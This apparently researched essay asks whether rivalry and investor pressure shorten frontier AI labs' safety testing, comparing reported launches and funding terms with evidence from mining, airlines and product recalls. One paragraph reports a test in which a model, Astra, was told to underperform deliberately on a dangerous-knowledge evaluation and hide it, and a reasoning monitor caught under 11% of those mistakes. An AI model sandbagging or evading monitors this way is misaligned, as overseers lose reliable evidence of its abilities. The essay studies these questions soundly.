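On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside groups only days to test new models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays the newspaper's comparison of six months of testing for GPT-4 with just days for o3. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the newspaper had eight sources. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

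The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's safety systems, replied that OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The company also cited the efficiency of automated tests.

The contrast between six months and a few days is probably too strong. The GPT-4 figure covers the whole testing period, whereas the later one covers the time that only some testers got. METR, for example, had about three weeks with o3. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, when it had few paying customers, much smaller compute bills and hardly any direct chatbot competitors. All of that had changed by 2025, so the drop in testing time can't show which change mattered.

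OpenAI had said it would check for dangerous abilities by training special versions of its models on, for example, biology data, to see what a determined user could get out of them. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini included such a result for GPT-4o but not for any newer model. Testers also worked on *checkpoints*, versions of a model saved before training ended. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the finished models.

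Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI changed its written safety rules. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes a new clause saying that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The clause is stronger evidence than anonymous testimony because it is the company's own policy, and it openly makes OpenAI's precautions depend on what rivals do. It doesn't mention investors or show that OpenAI has ever used the exception.

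The same revision ended pre-release tests of whether models could manipulate people's opinions. An outside safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this risk is hard to test before a launch. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 that week without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

### The "code red" before GPT-5.2

On 1 December 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a "code red" memo telling them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came out ten days later, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Before the launch, The Verge reported, citing people who knew OpenAI's plans, that the company had moved it up from later in December to the 9th (summarized in TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*).

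OpenAI denied that the memo had set the date. Fidji Simo, the company's head of applications, said the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Executives said selected customers had been using the model for several weeks, which would mean a working version existed before the memo.

Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI could have built the model over many months and then brought the launch forward. If it had planned to release GPT-5.2 at some point in December, it moved the launch up by at most 20 days. According to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* (2025), some employees reportedly asked for a later date so they could improve the model. None of these accounts claims that OpenAI cut a safety test to meet the date.

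Two accounts describe financial pressure on OpenAI. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Altman seemed worried about paying for $1.4 trillion of deals if ChatGPT fell out of favour. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed more subscription revenue to satisfy investors.

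Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman's memo told staff to delay other work, including advertising. Putting off a new source of revenue suggests that OpenAI was more worried about losing users, and with them future revenue, than about raising cash quickly. OpenAI had also declared code reds before, as its chief research officer said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), so the phrase makes the situation sound more desperate than it was.

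| Episode and account | Reason given for the haste | Names rivals? | Names investors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: Washington Post, in the Sun Journal | A launch date set by OpenAI's leaders | No | No |
| Testing time in 2025: Financial Times, in The Decoder | Keeping pace with Meta, Google and xAI | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.2: The Verge, in TMTPost | Closing the gap with Gemini 3 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.2: Wall Street Journal, in Keegan | Google's lead, and the cost of OpenAI's compute deals | Yes | No |
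| GPT-5.2: Fortune | Google's gains, and the need for revenue and new funding | Yes | Yes, in its own analysis |
| GPT-5.2: OpenAI, in Kahn | None; the model had been "in the works for a while" | Denies a direct response to Google | No |

In these accounts, rivals come up far more often than investors, and no insider says an investor asked for an earlier launch. This may partly reflect what employees can see. Everyone at OpenAI knew when Gemini 3 came out, but few would have heard a conversation between Altman and a shareholder.

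The Wall Street Journal's account comes closest to describing the compute and capital loop in practice, because it connects a rival's better model to lost revenue and then to compute bills. It is still a second-hand report of one executive's state of mind. It supports the claim that the loop added to the urgency at OpenAI, but not the claim that the loop shortened the testing of GPT-5.2.

### Other reasons for shorter tests

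OpenAI attributes its shorter testing times to automation, and it is at least partly right. Software can run in hours what human testers once did over weeks. For Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks to look for misbehaviour, which no team of people could have done by hand. But newer models are also harder to test, and faster tests offer little reassurance if a model can fake the results. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

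A small improvement also needs less testing than a big one. GPT-5.2 scored only about 5 percentage points more than GPT-5.1 on a standard programming test, so OpenAI could reasonably reuse much of its earlier safety work. But small improvements add up. On OpenAI's test of professional tasks, GPT-5.2 matched or beat human experts 70.9 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for GPT-5 four months earlier. If each version gets only the light check that suits a minor update, the combined change may never get the thorough check it needs.

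Labs may also do more of their testing during development. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, with roughly weekly meetings. The work covered GPT-5, which came out in August. Counting only METR's four weeks with GPT-5 would leave out this testing. Anthropic also said in September 2025 that government researchers had received its systems at several stages of development. Early testing gives a lab time to fix what the testers find, but the model can change afterwards, so someone still has to check the final version.

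Since June 2026 the US government has also influenced release dates, which makes it harder to tell what the labs chose themselves. Keegan reports that the government ordered Anthropic that month to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone. The Information reported that Altman later told staff OpenAI would first offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) confirms the request. The preview began on 26 June and, according to Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed*, the public got the flagship version on 9 July.

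Those 13 days are weak evidence of how patient OpenAI was. Altman reportedly described the staggered launch as the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible, so he may have accepted a short delay to avoid a long one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company had also spent several weeks attacking and repairing the model's safeguards before the preview. A comparison of release dates before and after June 2026 will reflect the government's decisions as well as the labs'.

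### Do Google and Meta hurry less?

If labs rush launches because they depend on outside money, Google and Meta, which have advertising profits, should rush less than OpenAI and Anthropic.

Google doesn't fit this prediction well. It declared its own code red in December 2022, after ChatGPT appeared, and rushed out the Bard demonstration a few weeks later. *Lab Behavior & Industry* notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. Google called the release experimental and published a card about three weeks later. The company had plenty of cash on both occasions, but in 2022 it had a different financial reason to worry, because a popular chatbot could take users away from its search engine, which earns most of its advertising revenue.

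A late model card is weaker evidence of a hurried launch than a short testing period, because Google may have finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro before the launch and been slow to write it up. Goldman and Kahn report that other companies in the industry had also published safety reports months late or not at all. Google gave outside testers "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, longer than most of the later testing periods at OpenAI and Anthropic, but that is one model from a calmer time.

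The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, because its engineers were struggling to make it good enough. Meta's profits meant it could afford to wait, and holding back a weak model costs little in sales. The delay therefore doesn't show that Meta would hold back a strong model for more safety tests. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks in 2026 for security reasons, even though it depends on investors.

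Outside evaluators could settle some of this if they covered all four companies, but they don't. The dated list of evaluation reports in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, which runs from March 2023 to September 2026, includes no Google or Meta models.

Even with complete figures, four companies would be a very small sample. If finance had no effect and the order from most to least hurried were random, Google and Meta would still be the two least hurried one time in six. The cases at Google show that a lab can rush without needing outside money, but not whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have tested for longer if they had needed less of it.

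## Whether investors have pressed labs directly

No public record shows an investor asking a lab to release a new model sooner. The nearest case is a text message from Microsoft's chief executive about when OpenAI should start charging for ChatGPT. Court exhibits, funding terms and press interviews show that investors asked labs for revenue, a new corporate structure, the return of a fired chief executive and a settlement with the Pentagon. The OpenAI employees who described hurried launches blamed rivals or the company's own leaders.

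### What investors can use

Shareholders have little voting power at the frontier labs. Anthropic's founders control 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the prospectus's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome". Amazon and Google have far more at stake than a typical shareholder, but their class of Anthropic shares normally carries no votes.

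| Lab | Votes and board seats | Known conditions on money | Investors that also supply compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its non-profit foundation appoints the board; Microsoft came out of the 2025 restructuring with about 27% of the shares but no seat | SoftBank's 2025 investment depended on the restructuring | Microsoft, Nvidia |
| Anthropic | The founders have most of the shareholder vote, and a trust elects most of the board | Revenue targets for $30bn from Google; capacity milestones for Amazon's money | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia |
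| Google, Meta | Their founders hold most of the votes | None known | None; they mostly own their chips |
| xAI | Elon Musk controls its parent, SpaceX | None known | Nvidia |
| Z.AI, MiniMax | Their shares trade in Hong Kong | None known | Alibaba, which also builds rival models |

Funding conditions are more useful to an investor than votes, because a lab that needs the next instalment has to meet them. A chip supplier could also threaten to deliver late. No supplier is publicly known to have done this over a launch, and the threat would be weaker against Anthropic because it uses several suppliers.

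Shareholders can also sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance shareholders' interests against its stated mission. If a public benefit corporation is listed, Delaware law lets anyone with at least $2 million of its stock sue the directors for failing to strike that balance. Shareholders could use such a suit to challenge a reckless launch or an expensive delay.

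Selling shares is an investor's simplest response, but it takes no money out of the lab. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* recounts that when the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold its roughly 8 per cent of Anthropic in 2024, other investors bought the shares and Anthropic kept the cash it had originally raised. Heavy selling matters to a lab if it lowers the price of the next share issue or the value of employees' stock.

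### What investors have asked for

| When | Who | What they wanted | How it became public | Did it concern a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Microsoft | $100m of revenue before its next investment in OpenAI | Testimony and notes from an OpenAI executive, relaying Altman | Only indirectly |
| January 2023 | Microsoft | A paid version of ChatGPT soon | Text messages in a lawsuit | Yes, but of a subscription rather than a new model |
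| November 2023 | Microsoft and other OpenAI investors | Altman's return | Text messages, testimony and press reports | No |
| October 2024 | Investors in OpenAI's $6.6bn funding round | A for-profit structure within two years | Press reports | No |
| March 2025 | SoftBank | A restructuring by the end of 2025 | SoftBank's own announcement | No |
| March 2026 | Several Anthropic investors | A settlement with the Pentagon | Press interviews, mostly anonymous | No, it concerned military use |

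Much of the evidence about Microsoft comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Microsoft was also a defendant. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, including private messages between Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

In mid-January 2023, shortly before Microsoft invested $10 billion, Nadella asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible. He wrote that the only real reason to rush was that OpenAI had run out of capacity and users were having a bad experience. He then asked whether Nadella had a preference, and Nadella answered, "Overall getting this in place sooner is best."

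This is direct pressure only in a loose sense. Altman had invited the answer, and the public had already been using ChatGPT for six weeks. The message didn't visibly speed anything up. Legal problems delayed the subscription, which OpenAI launched on 1 February, about when Altman had first planned. OpenAI also had its own reason to hurry, since it had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. There is no sign that it skipped a safety test to meet the date.

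The previous year's revenue target may have mattered more. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that $100 million in revenue was the goal people at the company cited most in 2022. Altman had told staff that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said OpenAI needed to reach it to justify another investment of up to $10 billion. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales team and its corporate business. A revenue target like this creates pressure to release products even if it doesn't specify any, because the lab needs something to sell.

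But the evidence for the target is second-hand, and Altman had a reason to make it sound firm because he was trying to motivate his staff. Microsoft doesn't seem to have enforced it. Fortune reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had expected less than $30 million of revenue for 2022, and Microsoft invested the $10 billion anyway. ChatGPT's success probably helped, although the two companies had been negotiating since the summer before it launched.

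### When the investor releases the model itself

Microsoft could sometimes release a model publicly without OpenAI's agreement. It licenses OpenAI's technology for its own products, including Bing, Office and Windows, as Lokmat Times explains.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises a New Yorker investigation based on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. The investigation found that Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint safety board the companies had set up to review releases.

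In February 2023 Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot based on GPT-4, five weeks before OpenAI released the model under its own name. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of launching too early, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by techyes. Within days, users found that the chatbot could insult them and give them false information, and Microsoft had to restrict it.

If these accounts are right, an investor twice gave the public access to a frontier model against the lab's advice, which is more serious than anything in the text messages. However, Microsoft acted as a customer trying to compete with Google in search, rather than as a shareholder protecting its stake, and it didn't change OpenAI's own release date. When a lab licenses an unreleased model to an investor, it gives up some control over when the model is released, so the investor has less need to press for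 an early launch.

### Altman's removal and return

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023 without consulting Microsoft, which learned of the decision 10 to 15 minutes before he did. The board had the right to do this without investors' approval, as the headline of *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) indicates.

Microsoft had other ways to influence the outcome. By the following evening it had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Nadella then publicly offered to hire them, which Microsoft estimated would cost about $25 billion. Reuters reported that other investors were considering legal action against the board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and by 21 November OpenAI had announced Altman's return.

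Microsoft also commented on who should join the new board. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors (GeekWire obtained the names from an unredacted exhibit). He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later became a director. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored him. Legally it could have, but ignoring Microsoft would have been difficult while most of the staff were threatening to move there.

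The dispute affected who could object to a launch, though it wasn't about a particular one. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had removed Altman, had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. McCauley testified that it was "extremely concerning" for a major release to happen without the board knowing. Both women left the board as part of the settlement. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the directors Nadella had suggested had a background in safety, and Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem.

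Microsoft therefore helped to reverse a board's decision although it had no vote on the board. A later board would have reason to consider this before overruling Altman on a launch, though there is no evidence that it has kept a board from delaying one. Microsoft later obtained an observer seat, which let it attend board meetings but not vote. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) reports that Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that it no longer needed one.

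### Money with a deadline

OpenAI's next funding rounds came with written conditions. In October 2024 the company raised $6.6 billion, and investors could reportedly ask for their money back if it hadn't become a for-profit company within two years. Thrive Capital, which led the round, got the option to invest another $1 billion at the same price if OpenAI reached a revenue goal, according to Reuters.

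SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, agreed in March 2025 to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. It announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI also needed Microsoft's approval to restructure. Microsoft had an effective veto over major changes because it had supplied 85 per cent of the money outside partners invested under the 2019 agreement. A Microsoft executive testified that the veto covered the restructuring.

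In the October 2025 restructuring, OpenAI promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, and the caps on Microsoft's returns were removed. The caps were already high. GeekWire reports that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, with that figure rising by 20 per cent a year from 2025. Removing the caps still gave Microsoft a share of any profits above them.

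These terms show that investors can make specific demands of a lab. SoftBank set a deadline and put $20 billion at risk, but its demand was about ownership. The demand didn't obviously shorten OpenAI's testing either, since METR got its four weeks with GPT-5 while the deadline was still approaching.

An investor who wanted faster releases would probably ask a lab to meet a revenue target rather than a launch date. A lab could meet a launch deadline with a model that hardly anyone bought, which would gain the investor nothing. A revenue target rewards launches that sell and leaves the timing to managers, who know the product better. Microsoft's reported $100 million target, Thrive's option and Google's conditions for Anthropic all follow this pattern. Someone who looks only for investors who demanded a launch could therefore miss the kind of pressure that investors have most reason to use.

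### Anthropic's investors and the Pentagon

Investors' clearest attempt to influence a safety policy came during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026, which did not concern a model launch. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The government then moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could have forced military contractors to stop using Claude.

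The venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives, and Amodei spoke to Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Seven people familiar with the talks said that investors repeated their support for Anthropic but wanted a solution to the dispute. Some investors were annoyed that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Investors worried most about sales to businesses and the stock-market listing that depended on those sales.

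The investors weren't united, though. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six Anthropic investors. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with the company's position, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the dispute would win it millions of supporters, and that Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, noted at the time that the company's largest backers mostly said nothing in public.

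Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's request, and the company still listed the dispute as a risk in its October prospectus. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic can resist its investors. However, the government contract was worth only about 1 per cent of its annual revenue, and some investors thought that giving in would alienate employees and customers. Resisting would be harder if all the large investors agreed and most of the revenue was at stake.

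### Pressure without a request

Managers often anticipate or ask what investors want, which leaves those investors little need to make demands. While negotiating Microsoft's 2021 investment, Altman wrote that his preference was "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". He also asked Nadella when to start charging for ChatGPT and, by Nadella's account, which directors Microsoft would accept.

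Anthropic faced indirect pressure in September 2026, ahead of its stock-market listing. Three people told Reuters that the company was considering releasing a new model before the listing to counter OpenAI's Astra (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). A week earlier, Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down. Some investors were reconsidering whether Anthropic still led the market for business AI. Others thought Astra wasn't much of a threat, because large companies are slow to change suppliers.

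None of the people quoted said an investor had asked for the launch, and one said the decision also depended on the new model's safety. Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos that month, but it isn't clear whether these were the models under discussion or whether the listing affected their timing.

The US government took Fable 5 off the market in June. Semafor reported that Anthropic staff hurried to Washington to deal with the problem, and that the company's coming share sale added to the pressure. A company trying to sell shares has a reason to want its best product back on sale.

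OpenAI avoided this problem by postponing its own listing. Altman said on 12 September that concerns about AI safety made it a bad time to list, though the reports of a postponement in July suggest that safety may not have been the only reason.

#### The share price as a judge

Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, expects a stock market listing to increase investor pressure on Anthropic. If the company makes a safety decision that hurts its profits, he told NPR, "the stock price will react", which gives investors a reason to press the company. He also thinks founders and employees, who now have fortunes in its shares, might oppose the trust that elects most of the board if the trust wanted to hold back a model for more tests.

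Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advised buyers to look for signs that stronger safeguards could slow product releases. Axios suggested that Anthropic's legal duty to weigh its mission against profit might lead some investors to value its shares less.

The first test after the listing came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. But the shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

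This single price movement has several possible causes. A 7 per cent rise would add about $105 billion to a company worth $1.5 trillion, over thirty times the sales that Anthropic might lose in a twelve-week delay, so investors can't have been reacting mainly to six weeks of sales. They may have liked the extra security, or believed the rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic also delayed training, so it wasn't holding back a finished model that customers were waiting to buy.

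Even so, the rise in the share price is evidence against the idea that shareholders automatically punish caution. It could also weaken indirect pressure, because managers who feared a fall have now seen a delay without one. A delay after a bad quarter, when a rival was already selling a better model, would be a harder test of shareholders' tolerance.

#### Employees as shareholders

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, an average of about $44 million each, though individual holdings must vary widely. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, but most of their wealth still depends on the share price.

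A safety decision that lowered the share price by 4 per cent would cost the average employee about $1.8 million on paper. That is a much stronger personal incentive than most outside investors have. Employees are also closer to the decision, because they run the tests, write the safety reports and tell executives whether a model is ready. Those with shares may already want what an investor would have to persuade someone at the lab to do.

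Anthropic evidently takes the problem seriously. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company was asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted not being happy about the idea. The question can't filter out everyone who cares about money, since most candidates can guess the preferred answer.

Owning shares doesn't always make staff want faster releases. The Anthropic employees who wanted to end public releases of its strongest models were still arguing for this within a week of the listing. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes researchers who wanted a bigger say on safety. Someone who already has $44 million can afford to lose some of it for a principle, and an accident could reduce the shares' value more than a delay would.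 The employees who object are probably not typical, so their example can't show how the thousands of others would behave.

When OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, the company was preparing to let employees sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and his departure put the sale in doubt. Nearly all employees backed his return. Both their loyalty to him and their financial interests gave them reason to do so, and it's impossible to tell how many would have backed him if the sale hadn't been at risk.

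#### What the companies say

On the day of the listing, Amodei denied that commercial considerations would set Anthropic's pace. He said the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it "will not bend to either business nor political pressure". The delay announced eleven days later was consistent with that promise, but Anthropic had more than enough cash to afford it.

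Others at the company have been less categorical. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing advanced models, said in a personal capacity that commercial pressure was one reason AI companies kept pushing ahead (City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). His statement deserves some weight because it is awkward for his employer, but he was speaking about the industry in general and didn't name an investor or a launch.

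### How much the lack of evidence proves

The absence of a recorded request is more informative for OpenAI than for other labs, because a lawsuit exposed Microsoft's private correspondence. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Microsoft had too much influence. A demand to rush out an unsafe model would have helped their case, but they published Nadella's preference about subscriptions instead.

Their search was still limited, because they were trying to prove that OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission and had less reason to look for arguments about launch dates. The court also never decided how much influence Microsoft had. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jury didn't need to consider whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its duties, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

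A rough calculation shows how much access to documents matters. Suppose someone thinks, before looking at any records, that there is a 50 per cent chance a lab's investors pressed it to release a model early. The figures for how likely a request is to become public are invented.

| | Lawsuit has opened the files | Files are still private |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a real request would have become public | 60% | 20% |
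| Chance that investors pressed, given that no request has appeared | 29% | 44% |

OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft up to 2023 are closer to the first column, so the silence makes a direct demand from Microsoft less likely but doesn't rule one out. Anthropic, xAI, the Chinese labs and most of OpenAI's newer investors belong in the second column, so for them the silence is very weak evidence that no demand was made.

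Founders may also want to move quickly for reasons unconnected to investors. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the intense rivalry between the two companies. Amodei has long argued that a safety-focused company has to stay at the frontier to raise standards across the industry. A founder who believes this has a reason to keep up with rivals even without pressure from shareholders.

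A few kinds of document would do much more to settle the question than further interviews:

- Board papers from before the hurried launches. GPT-4o in May 2024 is a good place to start, because Microsoft still had its observer seat.
- Messages between chief executives and their largest investors during the same weeks.
- The full milestones in the funding contracts, especially the revenue targets that Anthropic blacked out in its agreement with Google.
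- Internal launch schedules, including every change of date and the day each model passed its safety tests.

Launch schedules could show pressure that nobody put in writing. If launch dates were repeatedly moved earlier after meetings with investors, even when no rival had just released anything, investors would be the most likely cause, but competition would be a better explanation if the dates moved only after rivals' launches.

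## How financial pressure affects product safety in other industries

There are too few frontier labs, and too little data on their testing, for statistics to show whether money affects their safety work. Older industries have thousands of companies and official injury records. The companies' finances also change for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a tax holiday or a jump in the oil price, which helps researchers separate the effect of money from the effect of bad management.

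Studies of these industries point to four causes of haste that are hard to tell apart at an AI lab.

| Cause | When safety should suffer most | What should relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of cash | After losses, or when debts fall due | More money |
| An earnings target | When profits are close to the forecast | Missing the target, or beating it easily |
| Strong demand | When each hour of production is worth most | Weaker demand |
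| Rivalry | When several teams want the same prize | A prize that doesn't depend on finishing first |

### Companies short of cash

The most detailed evidence on how cash affects safety is about workplace injuries. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Cohn and Wardlaw used US government records from 2002 to 2009 for 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies. They could compare the same workplace across different years for the 7,918 that appeared more than once. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points as a share of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries per hour worked were 5.6 per cent higher the following year. At an average workplace, that would mean about 4.4 injuries a year per 100 employees instead of 4.1.

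Rising debt might only be a sign of poor management, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that gave companies cash or took it away.

| Event | Who gained or lost cash | Change in injuries | Change if cash flow shifted by 15% of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Companies with profits abroad gained | About 2% fewer | 8.7% fewer |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Companies with a lot of debt due soon lost | About 3% more | 11.9% more |
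| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Oil producers' other businesses gained when the price rose | About 3% fewer if the price rose 2.7-fold | 8.4% fewer |

The last column is less precise than it looks because Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate how much cash each company gained or lost. The credit crisis is the weakest test because injury rates in the two groups of companies were already moving differently before it began. The oil test covers only 150 workplaces at 19 oil producers. But all three results point in the same direction, and it is hard to think of another single cause that would explain them.

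*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) linked lower profits to higher accident rates at 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, its expected accident rate the next year fell by 7.4 per cent, for example from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average, so it can't be explained only by well-managed airlines being both more profitable and safer.

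In that comparison, the same rise in margin corresponds to 19 per cent fewer accidents at the smallest airlines in the sample, 13 per cent fewer at medium-sized ones and 5 per cent fewer at the largest, where the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Accidents are so rare that these differences could be due to chance, but reports of less serious incidents also showed the strongest effect at small airlines. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the federal regulator may supervise them more closely. Frontier labs are also large, but no regulator inspects them as thoroughly as the federal regulator inspects airlines.

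Earlier airline studies found little connection between finances and accidents, which Rose attributes to their small samples. Cohn and Wardlaw also discuss Filer and Golbe's contrary finding that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. This finding deserves less weight because the sample was small and a company can cut safety spending in ways that hurt workers without breaking a rule.

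*Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) is the main evidence on faulty products. It found that companies with more debt, or a greater risk of financial distress, had more frequent and more severe recalls. The tests included two sudden falls in industry cash flow. Because recalls are expensive, companies short of cash have a reason to avoid them, so the true difference in faults may be larger than the difference in recalls.

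Lenders sometimes apply the pressure directly. Loan agreements usually contain *covenants*, promises such as keeping debt below a set level, and a company that breaks one gives its lenders more power over its decisions. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that the resulting pressure to cut costs made work more dangerous for ordinary employees. Of these studies, this one is closest to an investor pressing a lab, although the lenders wanted lower costs rather than an earlier launch.

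Bankruptcy can have the opposite effect from the distress that precedes it. Phillips and Sertsios found that airlines in financial distress mishandle more baggage and arrive late more often, as Cohn and Wardlaw note. But *Are the Bankrupt Skies the Friendliest?* (Ciliberto and Schenone, 2010) found that airlines had fewer delays and cancellations during bankruptcy and returned to the old level afterwards. Neither finding is about accidents. Relief from debt payments may explain the improvement, since US law lets a bankrupt company suspend most of them while it reorganises. A bankrupt airline may also run fewer flights, which makes it easier to be on time.

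### When business is too good to stop

A company with plenty of money may still neglect safety because it would lose too many sales by stopping work. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates this problem from a shortage of cash, using quarterly records from 1983 to 2015 for US mines that produce 16 metals. World markets set the prices of these metals, and no single US mine is big enough to move them, so price changes affect a mine's safety but don't result from how the mine is run.

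In their model, a higher price affects accidents in three ways:

change in accidents = effect of faster production + effect of less training − effect of better equipment

Training takes miners away from digging, so it costs the mine more in lost output when metal prices are high. Better equipment mainly requires money, which the mine has more of when prices are high. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect will be larger.

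Higher metal prices made mines more dangerous. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 10 per cent, injuries per full-time worker rose by about 1.5 per cent in the next quarter. Inspectors on routine visits also found about 1.3 per cent more safety violations. Inexperienced recruits explain only part of the increase in injuries, because injuries also rose among people who had worked at the mine for more than six months.

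Charles and colleagues then isolated the effect of extra cash. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine, a rise in the silver price gives it cash to spend on the gold mine but doesn't make an hour of digging for gold more valuable. When the metals produced by a company's other mines rose in price by 10 per cent, injuries at a mine fell by about 0.2 per cent. So extra cash does improve safety, as Cohn and Wardlaw found, but when a mine's own metal rose in price, the incentive to keep digging outweighed that effect.

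A 10 per cent rise in the price of a mine's own metal led to about 1.6 per cent more injuries at mines in larger groups, which probably had easier access to cash, and 0.7 per cent more at stand-alone mines. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

This may be the most relevant of these studies for a rich AI lab, because pre-release testing has more in common with training miners than with buying equipment. A lab can pay for more evaluators and give them more compute, but it still gives up sales for as long as the tests last. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. If a new model accounts for a similar share of sales, delaying it by a week now costs about 14 times as much. The compute and capital loop can therefore give a successful lab the money to wait while also making the wait more expensive.

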